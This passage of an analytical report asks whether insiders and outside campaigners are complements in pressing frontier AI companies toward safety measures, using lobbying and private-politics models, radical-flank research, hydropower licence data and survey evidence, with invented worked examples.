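# Does Inside-Outside Complementarity Transfer to Frontier AI Governance?

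## What the claim says, and four ways frontier AI differs

Inside-outside complementarity is the idea that people seeking change from within an institution and people pressuring it from outside make each other more effective. It comes from research on lobbying, protest and campaigns against companies, and activists cite historical examples of it. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Joseph Miller, who leads the campaign group PauseAI UK, takes hope from British abolitionism. A small circle of parliamentarians, lawyers, religious leaders and former slaves started that campaign and lobbied lawmakers while popular support grew.

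Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mainly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google (through Google DeepMind). Governance means the laws, agreements and company rules that limit how these companies build them.

People who want tighter limits on frontier AI work from both inside and outside. Some do safety research at AI companies, and others hold government jobs. METR, an independent non-profit, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, test models for dangerous abilities. Among the campaign groups, PauseAI wants companies to halt work on the most advanced systems, and Stop AI opposes superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. ControlAI briefs British members of parliament, and CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, mostly advises officials. These people disagree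 about how to divide their effort, and part of the disagreement is about whether complementarity holds.

### Position, channel and demand

An insider seeks change through a position in the institution that makes the decision, or through trusted access to it. An outsider seeks change by putting pressure on that institution from outside, through protest, the press, the courts, elections or publicity. Which label applies depends on the decision. A Google engineer who argues against a contract in a company meeting is an insider to Google, but she is an outsider to the Senate when she writes to her senator about a bill.

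Research on lobbying uses "insider" and "outsider" a little differently. In *Insiders versus Outsiders* (2016), a book on lobbying in Europe, the typical insider is a business interest with direct contacts and good access to executive institutions. AI companies fit that description, but in most of the disputes discussed here, insiders and outsiders are trying to influence the companies.

Being an insider or an outsider does not determine which tactics someone uses. Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin (1994) revisited the insider/outsider typology for British policymaking in *Interest Groups and Public Policy* and criticised its users for conflating a group's strategy with its status. A group can court officials without winning their trust. Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy*, studied climate policy in Czechia, Finland, Ireland and Sweden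 and found that an organisation's type did not determine which channels it used. Greenpeace both lobbies and demonstrates, and fossil fuel companies both lobby and run media campaigns.

An activist's tone is also separate from her position. *How Activists Collaboratively Divide the Labor of Making Change* (Buchter and Lobbedez, 2025), a study of LGBT workplace rights in France, distinguishes position from posture, which may be persuasive or disruptive. Insiders sometimes threatened a company's reputation while outsiders offered it advice, according to *Insiders and outsiders* (2026), a summary of the study from Lobbedez's business school, NEOMA. An employee who takes a complaint to a newspaper holds an inside position but uses an outside channel, so an account of her case should include both facts.

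AI governance has many cases that mix insider and outsider work. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael (2026), a co-founder of CeSIA who has done both kinds of work, treats insider and outsider as ends of a spectrum. He warns that this distinction correlates with others, such as invisible versus visible work and the executive versus the legislature, but is not the same as any of them. A ControlAI briefing to a member of parliament, for example, is fairly insider-like but also fairly visible.

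The words "moderate" and "radical" describe demands and tactics, not whether someone is an insider or an outsider. An employee who argues in private that her company should stop training new models is a radical insider. A group that petitions for mandatory incident reporting is a moderate outsider. Social scientists call the help or harm that a movement's more radical groups bring to its moderate ones the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested it experimentally in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* and noted how little consensus there is about when factions help each other. Both factions in such an experiment may be outsiders, so a positive result is at best indirect evidence about insiders.

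### The test

People often put the claim as "both together achieve more than either alone". That is too weak. Fix a particular concession, such as a company's promise to let outside evaluators test a model before release. Let V(i,o) be the chance of winning it, where i is 1 if insiders are at work and 0 if not, and o does the same for outsiders. The roles are complements when

V(1,1) − V(0,1) > V(1,0) − V(0,0).

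The left side of the inequality is the value insiders add when outsiders are already pressing, and the right side is the value insiders add when nobody is. Rearranging the terms swaps the roles, so if outsiders raise the value of insiders, insiders raise the value of outsiders by the same amount. If the inequality is reversed, the roles are substitutes. Two invented sets of numbers illustrate the difference.

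| Who is at work | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Insiders only | 15% | 30% |
| Outsiders only | 10% | 25% |
| Both | 40% | 35% |
| Gain from insiders, no outsiders present | 10 points | 25 points |
| Gain from insiders, outsiders present | 30 points | 10 points |

The two roles together beat either one alone in both columns, but each makes the other more valuable only in the left column. A donor who already funds insiders would gain 25 points by adding outsiders in the left column and only 5 in the right. Yarmel (2021) argues in *On Choosing Where to Stand* that some distributions of approaches serve a movement better than others, so activists should look at what the movement already has before choosing an approach. In principle, the test measures how much adding an approach would help, given what the movement already has.

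The test is also demanding. Suppose insiders and outsiders each have an independent 30% chance of success, and either success is enough. Together they succeed 51% of the time, not 60%, because some of their successes overlap. Insiders then add 21 points when outsiders are also active and 30 points alone, so the two roles are mild substitutes. To be complements, they have to raise each other's chances by more than enough to offset the overlap. The result can also be worse than substitution. If a blockade persuades executives to stop listening to their own safety staff, V(1,1) may fall below V(1,0).

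The inequality comes from economics. Cassiman and Veugelers (2002), in *In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy*, applied it (with "at least as great" in place of "greater") to Belgian manufacturers, asking whether a firm's own research raises the return on buying technology from others. They found evidence consistent with complementarity, which reliance on basic research seemed to drive, but called their results inconclusive. Ennen and Richter (2009), in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, reviewed 73 empirical studies of complementarity in organisations. Studies of two or three elements at a time gave mixed results, while almost all studies of whole systems of practices found that the systems were beneficial. So nobody should presume that two activities are complements, and two that are complements in one setting may not be in another.

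### Four features that could change the answer

**Employment.** Many insiders in frontier AI are employees of the firm whose conduct is in question. *Cultivating dispersed collectivity* (Stoeber, 2024) points out that employees have access to internal knowledge and political processes that outside activists lack. The forum essay *Ten people on the inside* applies the complementarity claim to these employees. It describes a scenario with about ten careful staff at an AI company, who have a minimal budget, and a much larger number of concerned people elsewhere whose exportable research multiplies what the ten can do.

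The same job also gives employees reasons to hold back. Another forum essay, *Let's have more partial insiders*, lists non-disclosure agreements, equity, friendships and an identity tied to the company. Protesters who face no risk of reprisal are more likely to use disruptive tactics, according to E-International Relations' *Why Do Some Social Movements Succeed While Others Fail?*. The French LGBT activists also drew salaries from their targets, so employment alone doesn't distinguish the AI case. But an inclusive workplace policy costs a firm little, whereas a limit on frontier models restricts the product that gives the employee's shares their value. Does outside pressure give such an insider more influence, or does it lead her to side with her employer?

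**The technical barrier.** A shopper can understand a cage for hens from a photograph. To judge whether a model is dangerous, or whether a promised safeguard works, someone may need the model itself, its training data, the company's incident reports and knowledge of what it plans to train next. *Let's have more partial insiders* lists many such things. It also introduces the term partial insider for a non-employee with some of an employee's access, such as a contracted evaluator, and gives METR and the UK institute as examples. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with employee-like access but remains independent.

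The essay's author insists that companies choose to tie this access to employment and could stop doing so, and thinks people overestimate how often open critics lose access. That is an opinion, but it can be checked. People also disagree about the wider public. In Transformer's report, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, fears that a broad anti-AI alliance would fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the problem. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab replies that specialists underestimate the public. Can outsiders without access direct their pressure at the right target, and can partial insiders help them identify it without losing their own positions?

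**Salience** is how much weight the public gives an issue compared with others, as distinct from which side it takes. Polls on AI mostly measure the latter. Transformer cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 72% of respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. A politician can learn from this that regulation is popular, but not whether anyone will base their vote on it.

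Attention to AI also seems to follow events more than campaigns. Charbel-Raphael judges that two incidents in 2026 did more to alert people than any open letter had. One was the appearance of Anthropic's Mythos model, which alarmed officials about hacking, and the other was a clash between Anthropic and the US Department of War. He adds that the alarm over hacking has not spread to biological risks or to loss of control over AI. The abolitionists had two decades between founding their committee in 1787 and the Act of 1807 that banned the slave trade. If attention to AI comes in bursts that campaigners can't schedule, it is unclear whether it lasts long enough for an insider to use it.

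**Who decides.** Protest usually targets a government, or a firm that a government could ultimately compel. Frontier AI companies decide many of the important questions themselves. Charbel-Raphael notes that the EU's AI Act does not cover military uses or models that a company uses only internally. *Foundational beliefs* (2026) cites the Department of War's conflict with Anthropic as a reason to doubt strategies that need government to lead.

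Some outsiders have therefore turned to private politics, meaning campaigns that aim to change a firm's conduct directly rather than through law. In 2025 Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. A firm facing such a campaign has to weigh what it expects to lose to rivals if it accepts a limit that they do not. Staff and protesters may both persuade a chief executive that a limit is right and still fail, because neither can bind the firm's competitors. This leaves open whether insiders and outsiders still help each other when the decision-maker's main worry is a competitor. Government still plays a role, and Transformer credits insiders with real gains there, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though it notes that the Trump administration rescinded the order.

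### What counts as evidence

Suppose a company delays a model after its own researchers objected and protesters gathered outside its offices. An observer sees the outcome with both groups present, but not what would have happened with only the researchers, only the protesters, or neither. Complementarity is a claim about all four rows of the table.

Adding more successes of the same kind does not fill the blanks, because insiders and outsiders may both join fights that are already nearly won. Cassiman and Veugelers make this point about firms, noting that a positive correlation between two activities is neither necessary nor sufficient for complementarity, since an unobserved factor may drive both. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, showed that several standard statistical procedures can share the same bias,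 so agreement among them offers little reassurance. Activism has a similar problem. Wagner and colleagues found that groups tend to use the tactics of their collaborators and of like-minded groups, so the mix of roles in a campaign may reflect who knows whom.

Economists can compare many firms, but frontier AI has only a few companies and a short list of concessions, so the evidence has to come from cases. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, sorts the ways of establishing influence into process-tracing (following a decision step by step), attributed influence (asking people who had it) and preference attainment (comparing the result with what each group wanted). All three have shortcomings, but preference attainment is the least useful here because insiders and outsiders often want overlapping things, and their influence can't be separated by looking at the result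 alone.

The order of events is the easiest thing to check and the best at ruling claims out. If a company settled on a concession before a protest began, the protest did not help insiders win it. Finding that the protest came first proves much less. That order becomes informative when the record also shows how one role helped the other, as when a manager rejects a proposal from her safety team and then reopens it after press coverage.

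A similar case that lacked one role is stronger evidence because it fills in another row, but it still provides only half the test. Comparing a company that faced both staff and protesters with one that faced only protesters estimates V(1,1) − V(0,1), which is what staff added when protesters were present. Staff might have added just as much without protesters. Checking this requires a second comparison, between a case with only insiders and a case with neither insiders nor outsiders.

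Decision-makers' own accounts are the most direct evidence of what changed their minds. But an executive has reasons to credit her own judgement or her colleagues over outside protesters, and campaigners are tempted to credit the protesters. Private work is especially hard to trace. Charbel-Raphael classes 70% of CeSIA's work as memos and letters to a single policymaker. When he suggested that such work lay behind major policy outcomes, a reader who works closely with the same French institutions doubted that CeSIA's contribution could be measured.

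Each case also needs to be compared with the best rival explanation that leaves out complementarity. A company may delay a model because it is not ready. A legislature may pass a bill because the industry has decided it can tolerate it. An accident may prompt staff and protesters to act and separately frighten the board. If such an explanation fits the dates and testimony just as well, the case does not support complementarity, however many insiders and outsiders took part.

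## How the classic models work and what they assume

To recognise complementarity in a case, an observer needs some idea of how one role could help the other. Social scientists have worked out three mechanisms in detail. In Stephane Wolton's model of lobbying, a politician writes a larger or smaller bill depending on how hard she thinks outside groups could campaign. In David Baron's models of private politics, firms deal with a friendly activist to escape a hostile one. In the radical flank game, from the study of social movements, a target must decide whether to concede to a movement with a moderate and a radical wing.

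### One bill and two lobbies

*Lobbying, Inside and Out* (Wolton 2016) distinguishes two ways an interest group can spend money. Inside lobbying, which covers campaign contributions and hired lobbyists, shapes what a bill contains. Outside lobbying, which in the model means advertising about the issue, affects whether the bill passes. Most earlier studies counted only inside spending, which Wolton argues is the wrong measure, and found that it had little effect on politicians' decisions.

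His game has three players: a politician who wants a reform, a group that wants it too, and a group that prefers the status quo. A bill can have any size from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, the reform that the politician and the friendly group like best. Each group is either strong, meaning that it can lobby cheaply, or weak, and only the group itself knows which. They move in this order:

1. Each group tells the politician whether it is strong and spends as much as it likes on inside lobbying.
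2. The politician chooses the size of the bill.
3. The opposing group decides whether to campaign against the bill. If it doesn't, the bill passes.
4. If it does, the politician can drop the bill, defend it by herself, or ask the friendly group for help, which halves her own cost.
5. If she asks, the friendly group decides whether to pay for a campaign in the bill's defence.

A bill that nobody defends fails. A bill that somebody defends passes with a fixed probability.

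Fighting a bill is worth the money only if the bill is big enough. Suppose a campaign kills a defended bill half the time. (The numbers in this example meet the model's conditions but are not Wolton's.) If a campaign costs a weak group 0.45, it will put up with any bill up to 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, because fighting the bill would save, on average, no more than the campaign costs. If a campaign costs a strong group 0.2, its limit is 0.4.

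The politician prefers a bill of 0.9, so a strong group wants her to know that it is strong. Telling her isn't enough, because a weak group could make the same claim to get a bill that is 0.5 smaller. The strong group therefore does enough inside lobbying that copying it would cost a weak group the full 0.5. The strong group lobbies more cheaply, so the same amount of lobbying costs it only about 0.22. The politician correctly concludes that the group is strong and proposes 0.4, and nobody campaigns.

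The signal works only if the strong group's campaign cost falls within a narrow range. If defending a bill alone costs the politician 0.15, she can expect 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 from proposing the full reform and fighting for it, so she won't offer a strong group less than 0.35. If the strong group's campaign costs almost as much as the weak group's, paying to stand out isn't worthwhile. With these numbers, the strong group's cost must lie between 0.175 and 0.225. Outside that range, strong and weak groups behave alike at the inside stage, and the politician relies on her prior guess about which kind she faces.

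In this game, inside spending shows only that the group is able to campaign, and it would change nothing if the group lacked that ability. Inside spending and the capacity for outside work are therefore complements for a group that has both channels. But when the politician has no strong ally, an opposing group actually campaigns only if it has failed to shrink the bill beforehand. Counting campaigns would thus miss the cases in which the threat of campaigning worked best, and the same may be true of counting protests outside AI companies.

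This concerns a group that resists reform, which in frontier AI is most naturally a company lobbying against a law. Wolton's two groups are opponents, and neither does inside work for the other, so his model supports complementarity between allied insiders and outsiders only indirectly.

The closest thing to an alliance in the model is between the politician and the friendly group. Suppose a hostile campaign kills a defended bill 30% of the time, a compromise of 0.55 would keep the opponents quiet, and defending a bill lowers the politician's payoff by 0.2 if she does it alone or 0.1 if she has help. Alone, she can expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 from the full reform, so she takes the compromise. With a strong group's help, she can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the outside support leads her to propose the full reform.

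The alliance has a free-rider problem because the group would rather leave the whole defence to the politician. A strong group therefore has a reason to appear weak, and a group that really is weak sometimes has to spend money on inside lobbying to prove it, which Wolton calls pleading poverty. The published version, *Lobbying, inside and out* (Wolton 2021), associates inside spending with compromise, a sign of the status quo group's influence, and outside campaigns with comprehensive reform, a sign of the reformers' power.

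### A firm between two activists

In private politics, a firm makes the decision. Baron began the formal analysis of activist campaigns aimed at firms in 2003, and in *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (2012) he modelled one confrontational and one cooperative activist facing two firms. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) builds on that model. In its example, two companies, Adcom and Tracker, identify internet users for advertisers. One activist group, PrivacyPlus, offers to endorse one of the companies if it adopts a strong privacy policy. Another, Stryker, threatens a damaging campaign.

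Once the firms know how much harm Stryker could do, each offers PrivacyPlus to give up a certain amount of advertising revenue to protect privacy. PrivacyPlus picks one firm, which adopts the policy it offered, benefits from the endorsement, and escapes the campaign. Stryker then goes after the other firm, which gives in by adopting a policy that costs it as much as the campaign would have.

Suppose the endorsement is worth $20 and the campaign would do $45 of harm to the loser. If Adcom won with an offer of $50, it would end up $30 worse off and Tracker $45 worse off, so Tracker should have offered $51. The incentive to outbid disappears only at $65, the value of the endorsement plus the harm avoided, where winner and loser are both $45 worse off. The winner therefore concedes $45 more than it would have for the endorsement alone, even though PrivacyPlus has threatened nobody.

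PrivacyPlus can also pay for part of Stryker's campaign. Baron and colleagues used the following figures in an online experiment that calibrated the model. The top row adds the case with no campaign.

| PrivacyPlus gives Stryker | Stryker spends | Harm to the target | Offer to PrivacyPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | $0 | $0 | $20 |
| $0 | $10 | $30 | $50 |
| $10 | $20 | $45 | $65 |
| $20 | $30 | $52 | $72 |

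The first $10 raises the offer by $15 and is worth giving. The second raises it by only $7, so an activist who cares only about her own results stops at $10. But the second $10 also wins another $7 from Stryker's target, so an activist who counts both gains, or a donor who funds both groups, will give the full $20. Baron and colleagues mention the Tides Foundation, which gave grants in 2013 to both the confrontational Rainforest Action Network and the Environmental Defense Fund, which works with companies.

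Whether the two roles pass the test for complementarity depends on how many campaigns Stryker could run if PrivacyPlus didn't exist, which the model doesn't specify. With a $45 threat, and counting the protection won at both firms, PrivacyPlus alone wins $20, while the two activists together win $110, with $65 from the partner and $45 from the target. If Stryker could run only one campaign, it would win $45 by itself. The roles would then be strongly complementary, because PrivacyPlus would add $65 when Stryker is there and $20 when it isn't. If Stryker could campaign against both firms at full force, it would win $90 by itself, and PrivacyPlus would add $20 either way. The cooperative activist helps because it turns one campaign into two concessions, which matters most when outsiders are too few to campaign everywhere.

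The firms offer less if they think PrivacyPlus may favour one of them. Suppose they believe that its bias towards Adcom could be worth anything from −$2 to $8. Adcom then offers $59 and Tracker offers $61, whereas both would have offered an impartial partner $65. PrivacyPlus still picks Adcom 60% of the time, even though Adcom offers less.

A partner's protection is also imperfect. Baron and colleagues describe how the animal rights group PETA worked with McDonald's for nine years on animal welfare. During that time a more extreme group, the Animal Rights Militia, attacked two of the company's restaurants in California. PETA itself ended the truce in 2009 and launched a campaign against the company. A firm that expects only partial protection will pay less for an endorsement. If an endorsement prevented only half of the $45 harm, the firm would, by the same reasoning, offer $42.50 instead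 of $65.

### Radicals, moderates and the target

In Baron's game, Stryker's behaviour cannot damage PrivacyPlus, a possibility that sociologists who study social movements allow for. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) cite Jo Freeman's 1975 finding that radical groups in the US women's liberation movement, such as lesbian and socialist feminists, raised the bargaining power of mainstream reform organisations by pushing for more than moderates would. Herbert Haines, who coined the term radical flank effect, found that moderate Black organisations in the civil rights movement received more funding as radical ones emerged.

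But radicals can also hurt, and third parties help determine which happens. Haines notes in *Radical Flank Effects* that people outside the movement decide who counts as radical, based on how legitimate they find a group's aims, language and tactics. The same group can therefore be radical to one audience and moderate to another. For example, a chief executive may consider a demand to stop training frontier models extreme, while a voter may consider it sensible.

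Baron and colleagues distinguish two ways in which radicals help moderates. They can make a target concede more to settle with moderates, as in Stryker, or they can make moderates look more appealing by contrast. Grandy and Hiatt describe a negative effect, in which people come to see moderates as just as extreme as the radicals, whose tactics draw more attention. They add that no earlier study had tested what determines whether radicals help or hurt moderates, and that most of the evidence comes from campaigns aimed at governments.

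In 2002, Devashree Gupta modeled the possibilities for nationalist movements as a game. Moderates move first and choose whether to distinguish themselves clearly from the radicals. The target then concedes or refuses. If it refuses, the result depends on whether it is strong enough to suppress the movement.

| Moderates | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their distance | Concedes | Moderates gain, radicals lose (positive flank effect) |
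| Keep their distance | Refuses and is strong | Both lose |
| Keep their distance | Refuses and is weak | Radicals gain, moderates lose (negative flank effect) |
| Stay close | Concedes | Both gain |
| Stay close | Refuses and is strong | Both lose |
| Stay close | Refuses and is weak | Both gain |

Moderates take a risk when they distance themselves from the radicals. Doing so lets the target settle with them alone, but if a weak target refuses anyway, the radicals take over the movement. If a strong target refuses, whether the moderates distanced themselves makes no difference. A positive flank effect therefore requires a target that has something to fear from refusing and can tell the moderates apart from the radicals.

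In Gupta's game, the radicals lose when the flank effect is positive, because the target makes mild concessions to the moderates and the movement becomes tamer. Suppose protesters demand an end to frontier training, and the company responds by adopting a testing policy that its own staff had proposed. This would be a positive flank effect in Gupta's game, but the protesters might well call it a defeat. The test for complementarity therefore specifies one concession in advance, since the protesters may have raised the chance of a testing policy without raising the chance of a halt.

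The game also has no insiders as such. An employee resembles the moderate who keeps her distance, since her job already distinguishes her from the protesters at the gate. But the company can discipline or ignore her in ways that a government can't easily use against an independent reform group, so the "refuses and is strong" rows may usually apply to her.

### A worked example

The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. A firm concedes a safety measure if

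c + r ≤ pD.

Here c is the direct cost of the measure, and r is what the firm expects to lose to rivals if it alone adopts the measure. If the firm refuses, p is the chance that outsiders will campaign against it, and D is the damage such a campaign would do. c, r and D are in millions of dollars.

Suppose c is 10, r is 0, and nobody is campaigning. Insiders cut c to 6, perhaps by designing a version of the measure that disrupts the product less. Outsiders raise pD from 0 to 7, for instance by creating a 35% chance of a campaign that would cost the firm 20.

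| Who is at work | c + r | pD | Firm's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | Refuses |
| Insiders only | 6 | 0 | Refuses |
| Outsiders only | 10 | 7 | Refuses |
| Both | 6 | 7 | Concedes |

Insiders and outsiders succeed only together, which is the strongest possible complementarity. But the margin is only 1, and several ordinary changes remove it.

| Change, with both at work | c + r | pD | Firm's decision |
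|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals won't follow, so r = 3 | 9 | 7 | Refuses |
| Public attention fades and pD halves | 6 | 3.5 | Refuses |
| Insiders cut c only to 8 | 8 | 7 | Refuses |
| Insiders' presence reassures the public, so pD falls to 5 | 6 | 5 | Refuses |

The reassurance case differs from the others because the insiders weaken the outsiders, which can even turn a win into a loss. Suppose outsiders alone could raise pD to 10, just enough to make the firm concede. If insiders then cut c to 8 but calm the public so much that pD drops to 7, the firm refuses. In Baron's game, PrivacyPlus demands something in return for protecting its partner from Stryker. Safety staff who stay at a company may give it some of the same protection without asking for anything, if journalists and politicians take their presence as proof that somebody responsible is in charge.

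A higher r, the cost of conceding alone, leaves room for complementarity but raises the pressure it takes. With r at 0, both roles are necessary when pD is at least 6 and below 10. Below 6, the two fail even together, and from 10 upwards outsiders win without help. With r at 3, both roles are necessary when pD is at least 9 and below 13. Some campaigns that would have worked with insiders' help now fail, and a campaign with a pD of 10, which outsiders would have won without help, now needs insiders. The inequality can't show whether any AI campaign can threaten damage on that scale, because that depends on the particular company.

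The example's clear result also depends on the threshold being known. Nobody outside a firm knows its costs exactly, and its own managers may not either. Suppose the firm's reluctance could be up to 20 higher or lower than the figures suggest, with every value in that range equally likely. The chance of a concession is then 25% with neither role, 35% with insiders only, 42.5% with outsiders only and 52.5% with both. Insiders add 10 percentage points with or without outsiders, so the two roles are neither complements nor substitutes.

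If values near the middle are more likely than extreme ones, whether insiders and outsiders are complements or substitutes depends on how close the firm already is to conceding. They tend to be complements when a concession is unlikely even with both at work, because each moves the firm closer to the point where the other can make it concede. They tend to be substitutes when a concession is already likely. A finding that insiders and outsiders helped each other against a very reluctant firm is therefore not a reason to expect the same with a firm that was close to agreeing.

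### What the models take for granted

Baron's cooperative activist is independent of the firms it bargains with. PrivacyPlus gets high offers because it can endorse another firm instead, and the offers fall once the firms suspect it has a favourite. Employees of frontier AI companies lack this independence. An employee insider can leave for a rival, which gives her some leverage, but while she stays, her employer doesn't have to bid for her approval. Her salary and shares also give her a reason to settle for a costlier design than the best one available, as when c falls only to 8, or to believe her managers when they say a limit would be ruinous. Wolton's politician may have to compromise with the opponents of reform, but she doesn't work for them. Partial insiders fit the models better, provided a company can't end their access when it dislikes what they find.

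The threat also has to last. In Stryker's model, the campaign follows automatically if a firm loses the bidding, and the winning firm carries out its whole offer at once. In Wolton's, the politician shrinks her bill because she expects that the opposing group will still be able to campaign when the bill comes up. In practice, time passes between a promise and its fulfillment, and salience can change in the meantime. Robnett and Trammell suggested in a 2004 conference paper that radicals help moderates while activism is at its peak and may damage the moderates' image once it declines.

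The effect of fading attention depends on when the firm pays. If the firm spends 5 of the 6 in the example on building a safeguard at the start, it will keep the safeguard after pD falls to 3.5, because only 1 remains to be spent. If the 6 is instead the continuing cost of releasing models more slowly, the firm can drop the policy as soon as public attention fades. Insiders who know that attention will be brief might therefore do better to ask for concessions with up-front costs.

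The firms in Baron's game can concede alone. A stronger privacy policy costs Adcom advertising revenue, but none of that revenue goes to Tracker, and Stryker forces Tracker to concede as well. r may be large when competing AI companies make the decisions, and insiders at one company can do little to lower it. Outsiders can lower it by pressing several companies at once or by winning a law that binds them all, as the bill in Wolton's game would.

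Firms sometimes solve the problem together. Baron and colleagues describe how the Rainforest Action Network campaigned against Citigroup over loans for projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples. Citigroup eventually joined three other banks in setting up the Equator Principles, a common standard for such loans, and a decade later 80 banks in 34 countries followed it. In the example, this brings r back towards 0. Whether four AI companies could do the same depends partly on whether each could see that the others were complying.

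The models also assume that outsiders can tell whether the firm has done what it promised. PrivacyPlus's partner always adopts the policy it offered, and Stryker's target gives up exactly as much as the campaign would have cost it, so neither can cheat. With frontier AI models, the technical barrier makes cheating, or quiet neglect, much easier. Suppose the firm in the example can spend 1 to announce the measure without carrying it out, and that it faces the campaign, which would cost it 7, only if outsiders find out. Faking then has an expected cost of 1 plus 7 times the chance of discovery, while complying costs 6. The firm complies only if that chance is at least 5/7, or about 71%. If exposure would do twice as much damage as an ordinary campaign, a chance of about 36% is enough.

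Outsiders without inside access may struggle to reach even a 36% chance. An employee who reports a broken promise, or an embedded evaluator with the right to publish, could raise that chance a good deal. This would make the outside threat more effective, a form of complementarity that none of the three models includes.

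## What studies of other movements and industries have measured

Researchers have tested parts of these models on paid online players, applications to build hydropower plants, and the British public during a week of motorway blockades. One study measured what players offered in a game, another measured how long regulators took to issue a licence, and several measured which groups people said they would support.

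### Offers under threat

Baron and colleagues used Baron's example, in which PrivacyPlus can pay for part of Stryker's campaign, in an online experiment. They recruited players through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and assigned each the role of a firm or an activist. They excluded players who seemed to have misunderstood the game, which left 837, or 72% of the total. Those playing firms said how much advertising revenue they would give up to win PrivacyPlus's endorsement if Stryker threatened to do $30, $45 or $52 of harm.

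The model predicted offers of $50, $65 and $72. The average offers rose with the threat but were $8 to $14 lower than predicted. Even at the smallest threat, the average offer was therefore between $36 and $42, about twice the $20 the endorsement alone was worth. Baron and colleagues think the offers fell short because the firms weren't sure PrivacyPlus would choose impartially.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers excluded anyone who lowered an offer when the threat rose, so the remaining offers could only rise or stay level. Nobody made an offer with no threat at all, so the $20 comes from the model, not the players. The players never interacted; the researchers combined their choices afterwards in a simulation. Each player spent 6 to 12 minutes on the task and was paid $1 to $1.50. Baron and colleagues say they meant the experiment to calibrate the model,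 not to test it.

Players' choices as activists are more informative, because how activists think is an assumption in the model. Of the 161 people who played PrivacyPlus, 32% gave Stryker nothing, although a gift of $10 would have more than paid for itself. Half gave $10 and 17% gave $20. Yet 58% said afterwards that they had wanted the best combined result for both activists, which required giving $20. Many players either missed the benefit of a stronger campaign or didn't act on it. Safety staff at an AI company might miss it too, although Baron and colleagues expect professionals to learn it from experience.

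Another group of players ran Stryker and could spend different amounts against the two firms. They spent about $21 against Tracker and $12 against Adcom, which already had a basic privacy policy. In the simulation, Adcom then offered about $39 and Tracker about $52, and PrivacyPlus still chose Adcom just over half the time. If activists treat AI companies the same way, the company with the best reputation for safety will have to make the smallest new concessions.

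### Delays to hydropower licences

Grandy and Hiatt, in *The Radical Flank Revisited*, studied 778 applications for US hydropower licences between 1987 and 2019. A federal commission issues these licences, but a state can delay or block one by refusing to certify that the plant meets the state's water quality standards. Environmental and fishing groups often opposed the plants. Grandy and Hiatt treated protests reported in newspapers as radical tactics and activists' formal objections to an application as moderate ones. They also measured how long each licence took, which averaged 4.7 years.

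They expected the result to depend on how much discretion a state's regulators had in interpreting the law. They measured this with an index of state laws that protect private property, since such laws restrict what regulators can demand of owners, and split the data into high-discretion and low-discretion states. The table shows their estimates as changes in waiting time.

| | High discretion | Low discretion |
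|---|---|---|
| Each formal objection | No clear effect | About 32% longer |
| Protests | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Added effect of having both | 90% longer | 33% shorter |

The last row is close to a test of complementarity because it gives the estimated effect of combining the tactics beyond their separate effects. Where regulators had a lot of freedom, neither tactic clearly delayed a licence by itself, but the combination added about 1,526 days to an average wait. Where regulators had little freedom, objections delayed licences, and protests seem to have undermined them, cutting about 560 days from the wait. In all the states together, the combination had no statistically significant effect, so an analyst who hadn't separated them could have concluded that combining tactics made no difference.

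Grandy and Hiatt attribute the reversal to who takes the blame. A regulator with wide discretion is responsible for the decision, so protests threaten its reputation, and it can ease the conflict by satisfying the people who filed objections. A regulator with little discretion can say that legislators wrote the rules, and the legislators can dismiss all the opponents as extremists. The same pattern appeared when Grandy and Hiatt measured discretion by the number of state agencies involved, reasoning that several agencies can blame one another.

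The researchers found no evidence that the groups filing objections were also organising the protests. If their explanation is right, insiders and outsiders may be able to help each other without a joint plan, and may also harm each other unintentionally.

The evidence is limited because both tactics were present in only 1.8% of the study's 5,885 observations (about 106), and the low-discretion group contains far fewer applications than the high-discretion group (187 against 592). A damaging dam might also attract both protests and objections and take longer to review even without them. That could account for part of the 90%, but we would then expect delays in low-discretion states too, where the study found the opposite.

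The larger problem is that waiting times don't show whether fish or rivers got better protection. Protesters wanted regulators to refuse licences or remove dams, while objectors often wanted protection for a river. Only 5% of the applications ended in rejection or withdrawal, so opponents mostly gained time. Delay costs a firm money and gives it a reason to settle. In an exploratory analysis, companies that dealt early with the concerns of regulators and moderate groups suffered less from the combination of protests and objections. Those companies may have conceded something valuable, or they may have defused the opposition without giving up much.

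An AI company's chief executive resembles the high-discretion regulator, because she decides whether to release a model and can't say that a legislature made her do it. But she can blame her competitors, and if the public accepts that excuse, protests may do little to make her listen to her own safety staff. Grandy and Hiatt suggest, but didn't test, that companies selling directly to consumers may be more exposed to a positive radical flank effect than those selling to other businesses, and that there may be no effect if managers think the public cares little about the issue.

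### Support for moderate groups

Most other research measures public opinion. In November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. The research group Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and commissioned YouGov to survey the same people before and after the protests. The first survey had 1,741 respondents, and 1,415 of them also answered the second. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, a net gain of roughly 37 respondents. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

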